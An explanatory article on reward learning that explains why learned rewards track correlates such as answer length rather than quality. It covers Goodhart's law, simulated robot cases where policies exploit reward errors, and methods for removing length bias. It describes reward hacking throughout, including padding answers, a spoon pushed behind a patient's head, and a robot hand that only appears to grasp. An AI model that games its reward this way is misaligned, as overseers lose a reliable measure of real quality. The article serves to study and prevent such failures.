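# Methods for making learned rewards depend on what matters rather than on what correlates with it

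## What a reward should depend on, and how it is learned

Reward learning is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write a formula for what the system should achieve. A programmer can check by rule whether a chess game ended in mate, but no such rule exists for whether an answer to a medical question is helpful. Instead, people compare answers, and a *reward model* learns from their judgements (or from those of another AI) to score any answer. Engineers then train a second system, the *policy*, to produce answers with high scores. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which in a chatbot are the words of the answer. When the judges are human, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It became a standard stage in training chat assistants after OpenAI described its InstructGPT model in 2022.

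The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. This may differ from the *true reward*, the quality the designers want, because the reward model learns from a limited set of examples in which many features are correlated. Good answers tend to be longer, more polite and better laid out than bad ones, so a reward model that relies on length can predict human choices quite well and still be a bad target for optimisation.

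### Constituents and correlates

A *constituent* of a good outcome is a feature that is part of what makes the outcome good. A *correlate* is a feature that accompanies good outcomes in the data but doesn't make them good. For example, the taste of the food is a constituent of a good restaurant dinner, while the queue at the door is a correlate. A tourist who picks the restaurant with the longest queue will usually eat well, but an owner who pays people to stand in the queue makes it longer without improving the food.

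For a language model, the factual accuracy of an answer is a constituent, and its length is a correlate in most tasks. What counts as a constituent depends on the goal, which varies with the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses conciseness as its example. A summary should be more concise than creative writing, so no single level of conciseness is right for both. The examples below assume a task in which extra length has no value in itself to the reader.

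The restaurant owner's failure is a case of *causal Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds, using the example of a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric that has so far tracked it. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for its noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the world into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals breaks that relationship. In causal Goodhart, the regulator breaks it by intervening to raise the metric, because "the causal pathway can change such that the proxy no longer tracks the goal". Acting on a correlate of the goal then leaves the goal itself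 unchanged or worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant give three ways for this to happen. The regulator may act on a shared cause of the goal and the metric. For example, a teacher may drill general test-taking skills, after which scores on two different tests agree less than they did before. The regulator may also fix a variable that lies on the path from goal to metric, or set the metric directly, as a teacher does by changing grades without improving anyone's learning. All of this can happen even when the regulator starts with accurate information. A builder with an accurate map of wind speeds can make it inaccurate by putting up windmills, because the windmills slow the wind.

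### From preference pairs to a policy

A reward is learned from *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking one answer as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics of the field, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements. A user asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer, more cautious and more courteous. The label is a single bit that records none of these reasons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) argues that one comparison compresses a judgement about many qualities, so the model can hardly separate the qualities that led to the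 choice from the rest.

To get from labels to scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

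Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 points 88%. Engineers usually build the reward model by taking a language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusting the whole network to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. A pair in which the winner leads by 2 points adds 0.13 to the loss, a pair with equal scores adds 0.69, and a pair in which the winner trails by 2 points adds 2.13. Only gaps between scores enter, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The reason why the winner won does not enter either. Any feature that helps to predict winners lowers the loss, and in the example about South Africa length would do as well as accuracy.

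With the reward model in hand, the engineers train the policy $\pi$. They normally start from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a language model that has already learned to imitate good human answers, and they charge the new policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

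The penalty term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It compares each answer's probability under the new policy with its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the term penalizes drift from the reference policy. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from answers of a certain kind, and its scores are less trustworthy for very different answers.

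This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues derive on the way to other results:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy reweights the reference policy's answers by score. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$.

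It is less clear how much the penalty protects the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. In their runs, the drift penalty had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. They add that this result could be quite sensitive to the training settings.

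*Best-of-N* uses the reward model without training the policy further. The policy draws N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. N = 1 is the original policy, and a larger N optimizes the reward more strongly. The drift from the original policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 6 for a thousand draws and only about 10 for sixty thousand. Best-of-N is easy to set up and works with almost any model, which also makes it convenient for studying reward models. It doesn't protect against a bad reward model, though, and Liu and colleagues note that a larger N may make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

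### Observation and intervention

Suppose a team measures the quality and length of many answers, both in standard deviations from the average, and finds a correlation of 0.8. If the relationship is linear, an answer's expected quality is 0.8 times its length, so answers that are 2 standard deviations longer than average are, on average, 1.6 standard deviations better than average.

Now take an average answer and pad it. Restate the question, repeat the conclusion, add some pleasantries, and stop when the answer is 2 standard deviations longer. Its quality has changed by nothing. In both cases there is an answer of length +2 on the table, and the expected quality is 1.6 in one case and 0 in the other. Statisticians write the difference as

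$$\mathbb{E}[\,Q \mid L = 2\,] = 1.6, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,Q \mid do(L = 2)\,] = 0.$$

The bar means "among answers that happen to have this length". The *do* notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means "after someone sets the length to this value".

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It shows where the two numbers come from. Gao and colleagues suggest a suitable graph when they say, in discussing length, that informative answers tend to be both long and good.

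$$\text{length} \;\longleftarrow\; \text{information} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{quality}$$

Suppose the information in an answer affects both its length and its quality, but neither of those affects the other. If length and quality each equal 0.894 times the information, plus independent noise, their correlation is 0.894 squared, or 0.8, which matches the data. The quality to expect from a longer answer then depends on why it is longer. In the observed data, an answer 2 standard deviations longer is on average 1.6 standard deviations better, because longer answers tend to contain more information. Padding an answer adds no information, so its quality doesn't change. If a writer makes an answer 2 standard deviations longer purely by adding information, quality rises by 2.0 standard deviations. This is more than the 1.6 in the observed data because some of the long answers there were long by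 chance.

A reward model that adds 0.8 points for each standard deviation of length predicts well on these data. But a policy that learns to pad its responses by two standard deviations will gain 1.6 points without improving them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is direct manipulation of the metric.

Best-of-N behaves differently. Suppose the policy draws 27 answers with the same statistics as the data, and the reward model picks the longest. The longest of 27 draws lies on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected quality is 1.6. Picking by quality itself would have given 2.0. The 0.4 difference is regressional Goodhart, the loss from selecting on a noisy measure. Nobody has padded the answers, so this is not causal Goodhart as Manheim and Garrabrant define it. They reserve that term for intervention, and hold that selection based on a mistaken causal model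 only makes regressional or extremal effects worse. Manheim repeats the point in a follow-up, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, where his example of causal Goodhart is a campaign to kill birds that eat crops, which overlooks that the birds also eat other pests. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, applying it when one "selects" on length, and they expect it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

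The 1.6 in the best-of-N case may not hold, however, because the correlation of 0.8 describes the whole collection, which covers many prompts and perhaps many models, while best-of-N compares one policy's answers to one prompt. If that policy has limited knowledge of the topic, all 27 answers may contain roughly the same information. Their lengths then differ only by chance, and picking the longest gains nothing.

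The exact solution to the drift-penalised objective only reweights answers that the reference policy would already give, so in theory it is also a form of selection. But training reaches that solution, if at all, through many small steps, each starting from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that this training drifts much further from the reference policy than best-of-N does for the same amount of optimisation. That could plausibly allow a habit like padding, rare in the reference policy, to become common.

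### What causes a label, and what makes an answer good

So far the raters in the example have judged only quality. Suppose they also like long answers for their own sake, as a good deal of evidence suggests they do. The graph then needs an arrow from length to the label. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) uses such a graph, with one arrow to the label from the true reward and another from a "spurious factor" such as length. In this graph, length is a real cause of the label. If we padded a random half of the answers and asked the raters again, the padded ones would win more often. The experiment would correctly show that length affects the label, even though the padding is of no use to the reader.

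The features that cause a label are therefore different from the features that make up a goal, but papers on causal reward learning often merge the two. For example, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes causal Goodhart as reliance on features that correlate with the gold label but do not cause it. Under that definition, a reward model that has learned raters' preference for length does not show causal Goodhart, because length does cause the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list length among the features that may affect the reward a rater assigns, and a few paragraphs later give it as an example of a spurious feature. Both descriptions can be right, because length can affect a rater's label without being part of the goal.

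Finding the causes of a label is a well-posed problem, if a hard one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three assumptions that together suffice to read causal effects off ordinary preference data:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the one that this person would give to this pair.
- No hidden confounding: nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs a person sees and how that person judges them.
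- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of turning up.

The assumption about confounding is easily broken when users write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon, so the data make jargon look better than it would be for everyone else. Positivity is unattainable for whole texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker requirement that every combination of the relevant *features* should occur. Even this is hard to satisfy because some features rarely occur together, as complete answers are seldom succinct.

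They measured how a shortage of such combinations affects accuracy. UltraFeedback is a dataset that scores each answer on several qualities, and they defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on sets of pairs in which the two qualities correlated to different degrees, and tested them on new pairs in which the correlation was negative. The models picked the better answer in 64.5% of these pairs when the training data was uncorrelated, but in only 57.8% when the training correlation was 0.9. Guessing would give 50%. On new pairs that kept the training correlation, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a routine test would have missed the problem. Both qualities were constituents of the reward by construction, so the drop came purely from the correlation between them,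 which is 0.63 in the full dataset. More data can help when two features rarely separate, but if they never do, preference data provably cannot identify the cause.

Suppose these difficulties were solved and a method recovered the causes of the label exactly, showing that raters behave as if the score were quality plus half the length. Readers might benefit from length to that degree, with the raters reporting it correctly, or length might be worthless and the raters biased towards it. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are the same in both cases for every pair, including any pair an experimenter might construct by rewriting an answer, so neither more raters nor randomisation would tell the cases apart. A method that uses only labels must therefore return the same reward in both cases, and be wrong in one of them.

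Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that "true" in their paper means what the user believes is true. Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and intentions as the main limitation of their study, because they used a reward model as the judge, and a reward model has no intentions that its labels could fail to match. They mention a robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball but learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp it, because the appearance of a grasp caused the approval.

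Designers therefore have to add knowledge from outside the labels, and the main methods differ in what they add. In length correction, designers decide that length is not part of the goal and remove from the score whatever length alone accounts for. Pairing an answer with an unrelated prompt keeps its length and polish but removes its relevance, which exposes any part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt. In targeted rewriting, a language model changes one quality of an answer at a time, and the trainers label the new version as better or worse if that quality is part of the goal and as a tie if it only correlates with it. Training across environments uses data from several sources, between which correlations shift, to look for a reward whose relation to good outcomes stays the same in all of them. Step-by-step grading scores the reasoning in a solution as well as its result, so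 a solution with a correct final answer but a faulty argument no longer gets full marks.

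## A feeding robot whose learned reward was accurate and wrong

The failure these methods target is easiest to study in a simulator, where the true reward is a known formula that can be used to measure how well a policy did. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks. In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in the itch-scratching task, the arm scratches a given spot on a person's arm.

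The true reward for reaching has two terms:

$$R = -\lVert \text{fingertip} - \text{target} \rVert - \lVert \text{torque} \rVert^2.$$

The arm's reward penalises distance and effort. The feeding reward penalises both and also counts the food that lands in the mouth or on the floor, the food that hits the patient, and the force the robot puts on the patient's body. The scratching reward replaces the food terms with a term for scratching. The robot earns it only when the tool touches the right spot, moves between one contact and the next, and presses no harder than a set limit.

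To get preference pairs, Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They recorded 324 runs of it, replacing a fraction of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, so that the runs ranged from excellent to useless. A program then used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs of runs without error. The reward model was a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its inputs included everything the true reward depends on, plus measurements that don't affect that reward, such as joint angles.

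They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three repeats.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the two policies, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
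| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out failed training as the explanation. Reinforcement learning can get stuck and produce a bad policy even when the reward is good, but the learned reward would then still have given the better policy the higher score. In all three tasks, it gave the worse policy the higher score. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward predicts preferences well on held-out data, but optimising it produces a policy that does poorly on the true reward.

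### Behind the patient's head

In the feeding task, the error came from a single input. Let $d$ be the spoon's position minus the mouth's position along an axis running from the front of the head to the back, so $d$ is negative when the spoon is in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Along this axis, the distance term in the true reward is $-|d|$.

Most of the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, and few if any went behind the head. In front of the face, $-|d|$ and $d are equal$. For example, both are −20 when the spoon is 20 cm short of the mouth. A reward model that gives more points for a larger $d$ therefore agrees with the true distance term on nearly all the training data. The test runs came from the same procedure, so testing on them could not reveal the difference either.

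The policy then trains on this reward. Moving the spoon from −20 to 0 correctly raises the reward. The true term is highest at the mouth, but $d$ keeps rising as the spoon moves past it. When the spoon is 15 cm past the mouth, the true term is −15 and the learned term is +15, which is higher than the learned term's value at the mouth. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

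The reaching arm failed differently, by folding up and spinning very fast. In the training data, states with high angular velocity had slightly higher rewards, and the reward model had learned to add a small bonus for velocity. The bonus hardly mattered at the speeds in the recorded runs, but the policy could greatly increase it by spinning the arm far faster than in any of those runs.

Spinning is a clear case of causal Goodhart, because speed was only a correlate and raising it did nothing to bring the fingertip to the target. The feeding error is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. As long as the spoon is in front of the face, raising $d$ brings it closer to the mouth. This stops being true only in a region that the data did not cover. The two errors also respond to different remedies.

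### Changing the inputs, the data and the labels

Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that have no effect on the true reward, which they call distractors. In the reaching task, each removal improved the policy by about the same amount. In the feeding task, removing distractors didn't help, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which a reward for feeding needs.

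More data had mixed effects. Increasing the training set from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised feeding success from 5.7% to 60.3%. In the reaching task, it raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and success from 4.0% to 10.0%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was the only task where the learned reward stopped scoring the worse policy higher once it was trained on enough data. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

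One simulated user chose between runs with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations, shows how this can happen. In the feeding task, the distance to the true reward on the training data was smaller for the reward learned from noisy labels than for the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165), but it was larger in the situations that policies reached during training (0.164 against 0.130).

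Hiding information that the labels depend on made the results even worse. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and it succeeded in only 4.0% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward without seeing the food succeeded in 99.0%, because its reward still reflected when food had arrived. With full information, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97.3% of attempts in this comparison, compared with 60.3% in the table. A larger reward network may explain the difference, as feeding with the full dataset was the only case in which larger networks consistently helped. The feeding failure is therefore avoidable, but validation accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality across the experiments, and a designer without the true reward would have little else to judge the policy by.

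In the itch-scratching task, the policy could not scratch even with more data, larger networks, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. The network already had the measurements needed to determine this, but had not learned to combine them.

They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the reward model's training data. The penalty came from a separate network, trained beforehand to distinguish that data from the policy's behaviour. Policies did even worse, apparently because they could now exploit this network's errors too. The drift penalty for language models doesn't have this particular weakness, because it compares probabilities under two known policies.

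### Asking better questions

Tien and colleagues tried to correct the reward by collecting labels on the policy's own behaviour, which would include spoons behind heads. They took ten runs from the latest policy, labelled comparisons of these runs with each other and with the old runs, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The policies remained poor and the test error remained very low. They call the experiment preliminary, and it is unclear why the new labels did not correct the reward. Even when such a loop produces a good policy, the learned reward may fail to train a new policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, and the performance of the original policy can hide it.

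In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) worked with a fixed set of recorded runs and chose more carefully which ones to ask about. In several of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water anywhere.

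Their algorithm, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of runs. It uses a network with a probability distribution over its weights, and picks the run whose place in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about those weights. The user (here a program) compares this run with others in the list until its place is clear, and may call two runs equal. The run then counts as worse than everything above it and better than everything below, so a few answers yield many preference pairs.

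IMPEC had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. In one task with lava to avoid, it averaged 17.7, against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Only one task had a p-value below 0.05, so the evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Over 25 repeats of an experiment, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times (p = 0.082). The ordinary method became equally consistent only with 1,500 labelled pairs, five times the 300 comparisons that IMPEC used in total. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to it, which is a concern given how noise affected the robots. IMPEC also makes no new runs, so if the spoon never went behind the head in the recorded runs, its queries could not include an example of this.

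### Asking for reasons

Another option is to ask people why they preferred a run. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always has the same colour within a task, so colour predicts the label perfectly. Each label comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger", which a language model turns into a vector $\psi$. The run and the task have vectors $\phi$ and $\theta$ in the same space, and the reward $\phi \cdot \theta$ splits into two parts:

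$$\phi \cdot \theta \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,(\psi \cdot \theta)}_{\text{along the reason}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta}_{\text{everything else}}.$$

Training makes the first part account for the preference. The stricter version of the method also pushes the second part towards the same value for both runs in a pair, so that colour cannot explain the choice.

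The test swaps the colours. With camera images as input, an ordinary reward model picked the right run in only 16.7% of pairs when the task was picking up a cube. The stricter method reached 70.7% when trained on two tasks and 96.0% when trained on four. Reasons don't account for all of that gain, since going from two tasks to four also raised a model without reasons from 16.7% to 53.3%. The extra tasks probably helped because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. With direct measurements instead of images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs still resulted in 78.3% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary model.

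A program wrote these reasons, and unlike human reasons, they were always correct. Reasons would probably not have corrected the feeding robot's reward either. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" is a good reason for many of the robot's labels, but in runs recorded in front of the face, $d$ fits that reason as well as distance does.

### Inspecting a learned reward

A designer can also look for such errors in the reward model itself. A *saliency map* shows how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. For the feeding robot, the map showed the score rising with $d$ at a nearly constant rate, whereas in a correct reward the slope would reverse at the mouth. But Tien and colleagues computed this map along a run of the trained policy, when the spoon had already gone too far, and the slope has the right sign while the spoon is still in front of the face.

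Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, combined saliency maps with handmade inputs. Their agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block in a small grid. Applying the true rule takes two successive images, one showing where the block is and one showing the agent on top of it, but judging by the saliency map, the reward model seemed to use only the second. They guessed that it gave a point whenever no goal block was visible. To check, they removed the block, and the model gave a score close to 1. When they added a second block and placed the agent on one of the two, the score was close to 0.

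Yet a policy trained on this faulty reward in a grid with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Many changes to a reward, such as multiplying it by a positive constant, don't affect the best policy, and saliency maps don't distinguish these changes from ones that do. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object.

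Simpler models are easier to inspect. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained a small decision tree as the reward for CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright without leaving its track. The labels depended on both the pole's angle and the cart's position, but the tree learned a clear rule only for the angle, because in the training runs the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. A policy trained on such a reward still performs well from the usual starting position, so watching it would not have revealed the missing rule.

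### From robots to text

These checks work because each input is a named measurement or a simple picture. A reward model for text has no separate input for length or accuracy to examine or remove. Removing distractors, the step that helped the reaching arm most, therefore has no direct equivalent for text models.

Other differences favour language models. The robots' reward models were small networks that learned from scratch, while a text reward model starts from a language model that already represents a good deal about meaning. A chatbot's policy also starts out giving sensible answers, and training penalises it for moving away from them. The success rates in the table therefore can't be used to predict how often a chatbot's training will fail. The results on noise and hidden information are more likely to apply to chatbots, because human raters make mistakes and may judge an answer by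 facts that the reward model cannot check.

Experiments on text have reproduced the first half of the failure, in which a reward model predicts well in training but relies on the wrong feature. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a task in which the model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. Every group in training contained four fruits and one other item, so the model could succeed by choosing whatever was not a fruit. On other categories, these models often did no better than chance, which is 20%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a milder version of the failure when two correlated qualities stopped occurring together. Even a training correlation of 0.6 was enough to lower accuracy from 67.8% to 59.7%.

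## Taking answer length out of a learned reward

Length is the easiest correlate of quality to study in text because a program can count it exactly. Researchers had long noticed that chatbots' answers get longer during preference training, but mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from the added length.

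They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains open-ended questions with answers that people compared. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decide which answer counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions meant to make it worse. Training increased the average length of WebGPT answers from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), Stack answers from 203 to 257, and RLCD answers from 59 to 94.

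### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. If training had only made answers longer, the reward would rise overall but stay flat within bins. This was nearly the case on WebGPT, where the reward rose by 0.82 overall and by 0.02 within bins, so about 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is somewhat uncertain because the trained policy wrote few answers as short as those from before training. With a stronger drift penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

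They then threw out the learned reward and trained policies on a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length scores 1 point, and each 10% deviation lowers the score by 0.1. The comparison baseline was the longest of eight answers drawn from the untrained policy. A simulated panel of AI judges compared all of these answers with ordinary answers from the untrained policy.

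| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward based only on an answer's length did as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. A preference for long answers among the judges could explain only part of this result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won more often than the longest of eight answers did, although its answers were shorter, averaging 118 tokens against 141. Without the drift penalty, the length-only policy wrote longer answers but won just 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy reaches the target length by writing more descriptively. If so, the policy was partly adding information and some of its improvement was real,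 which complicates any correction for length.

The labels favoured length only mildly. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models depended on length much more. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward models remained unsure about most of them. The models became confident mostly on pairs where the labels preferred the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes came from scoring the longer answer higher when the labels preferred the shorter one. A small set of easy examples may therefore make the model depend on length more than the overall imbalance in the labels would suggest.

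One fix is to drop pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at every length difference. This worked well on Stack. The correlation fell to −0.09, the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and they beat the ordinary trained policy's answers in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, however, the correlation stayed at 0.62, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

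### Separating length during training

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept the data as it was and changed the reward model. Their model has two outputs, or heads, on top of the same language model. One gives a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r_Q + r_L) \;+\; \underbrace{|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})}_{\text{for winners and for losers}} \;+\; |W_Q W_L^{\top}|.$$

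The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores. The middle terms use $\rho$, the correlation across a batch of answers, to push the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation with it. The last term pushes the heads' weight vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards right angles, so that the heads use different features of the text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also normalise the weights, because the quality head could otherwise satisfy these conditions by shrinking its weights to zero.

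The length head can account for the part of the prediction that depends on length, so the quality head is freer to learn the rest. After training both heads, the engineers discard the length head and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

On test data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by people, the quality head's score had a correlation of −0.03 with length. Its accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Where raters preferred the longer answer, the quality head was less accurate than the ordinary model (82.4% against 86.8%). Where they preferred the shorter one, it was more accurate (45.4% against 39.3%) but still below chance. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and the quality head in about 73%, which is still more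 often than the raters preferred it.

This can happen despite a correlation of almost zero, probably because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose that answers to prompts that need long answers tend to score lower, but that among answers to any one prompt, the longer ones score higher. The two tendencies can cancel in the pooled correlation. But the policy always chooses between answers to the same prompt, where the preference for length remains.

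Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's score from GPT-4, acting as judge, against its average answer length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on the quality head outscored the best ones of the same length trained on an ordinary reward, with both reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. Eight college students compared answers from policies matched for length and also preferred those from policies trained on the quality head. Without matching for length, the judges' preference for long answers could have decided the result.

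### Charging the policy for length

A simpler method leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a charge for length while the policy trains:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\text{len}(y).$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ per character, a thousand extra characters cost 1 point.

It is hard to choose the size of the length penalty. Singhal and colleagues added $(1 - \text{len}/N)\,\sigma$ to the score, where $N$ is a length that the policy should not exceed and $\sigma$ is a running standard deviation of the reward. With this penalty, training on WebGPT and Stack failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of comparisons with answers from a policy trained without the penalty. Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that the relationship between reward and length changes as the policy's answers change, so a penalty that cancelled it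 exactly would have to change too. They used a fixed penalty instead and tuned it by hand. Their policies scored better at a given length than policies trained without a penalty, but the improvement was smaller than with two heads.

A length penalty can also have side effects on qualities that nobody was measuring. For example, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a policy trained with such a penalty was overconfident.

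### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and many engineers use one that somebody else has trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a sound reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they fit a smooth curve of score against length with LOWESS, a standard method of local regression:

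1. For each answer $i$, find the answers closest to it in length, up to a chosen fraction of the whole collection.
2. Give each of these neighbours a weight of $\big(1 - (d_{ij}/d_i)^3\big)^3$, where $d_{ij}$ is the difference in length and $d_i$ is the largest such difference in the neighbourhood. A neighbour halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way gets 0.02.
3. Fit a weighted straight line through the neighbours' scores and read off its value at the length of answer $i$.
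4. Repeat the fit several times with less weight on answers whose scores lie far from the curve, so that a few odd scores can't bend it.

The corrected reward is the original score minus the height of the curve at the answer's length. Because the lines are local, the method can correct for a bias that rises steeply among short answers and levels off among long ones, which a constant penalty per word cannot do.

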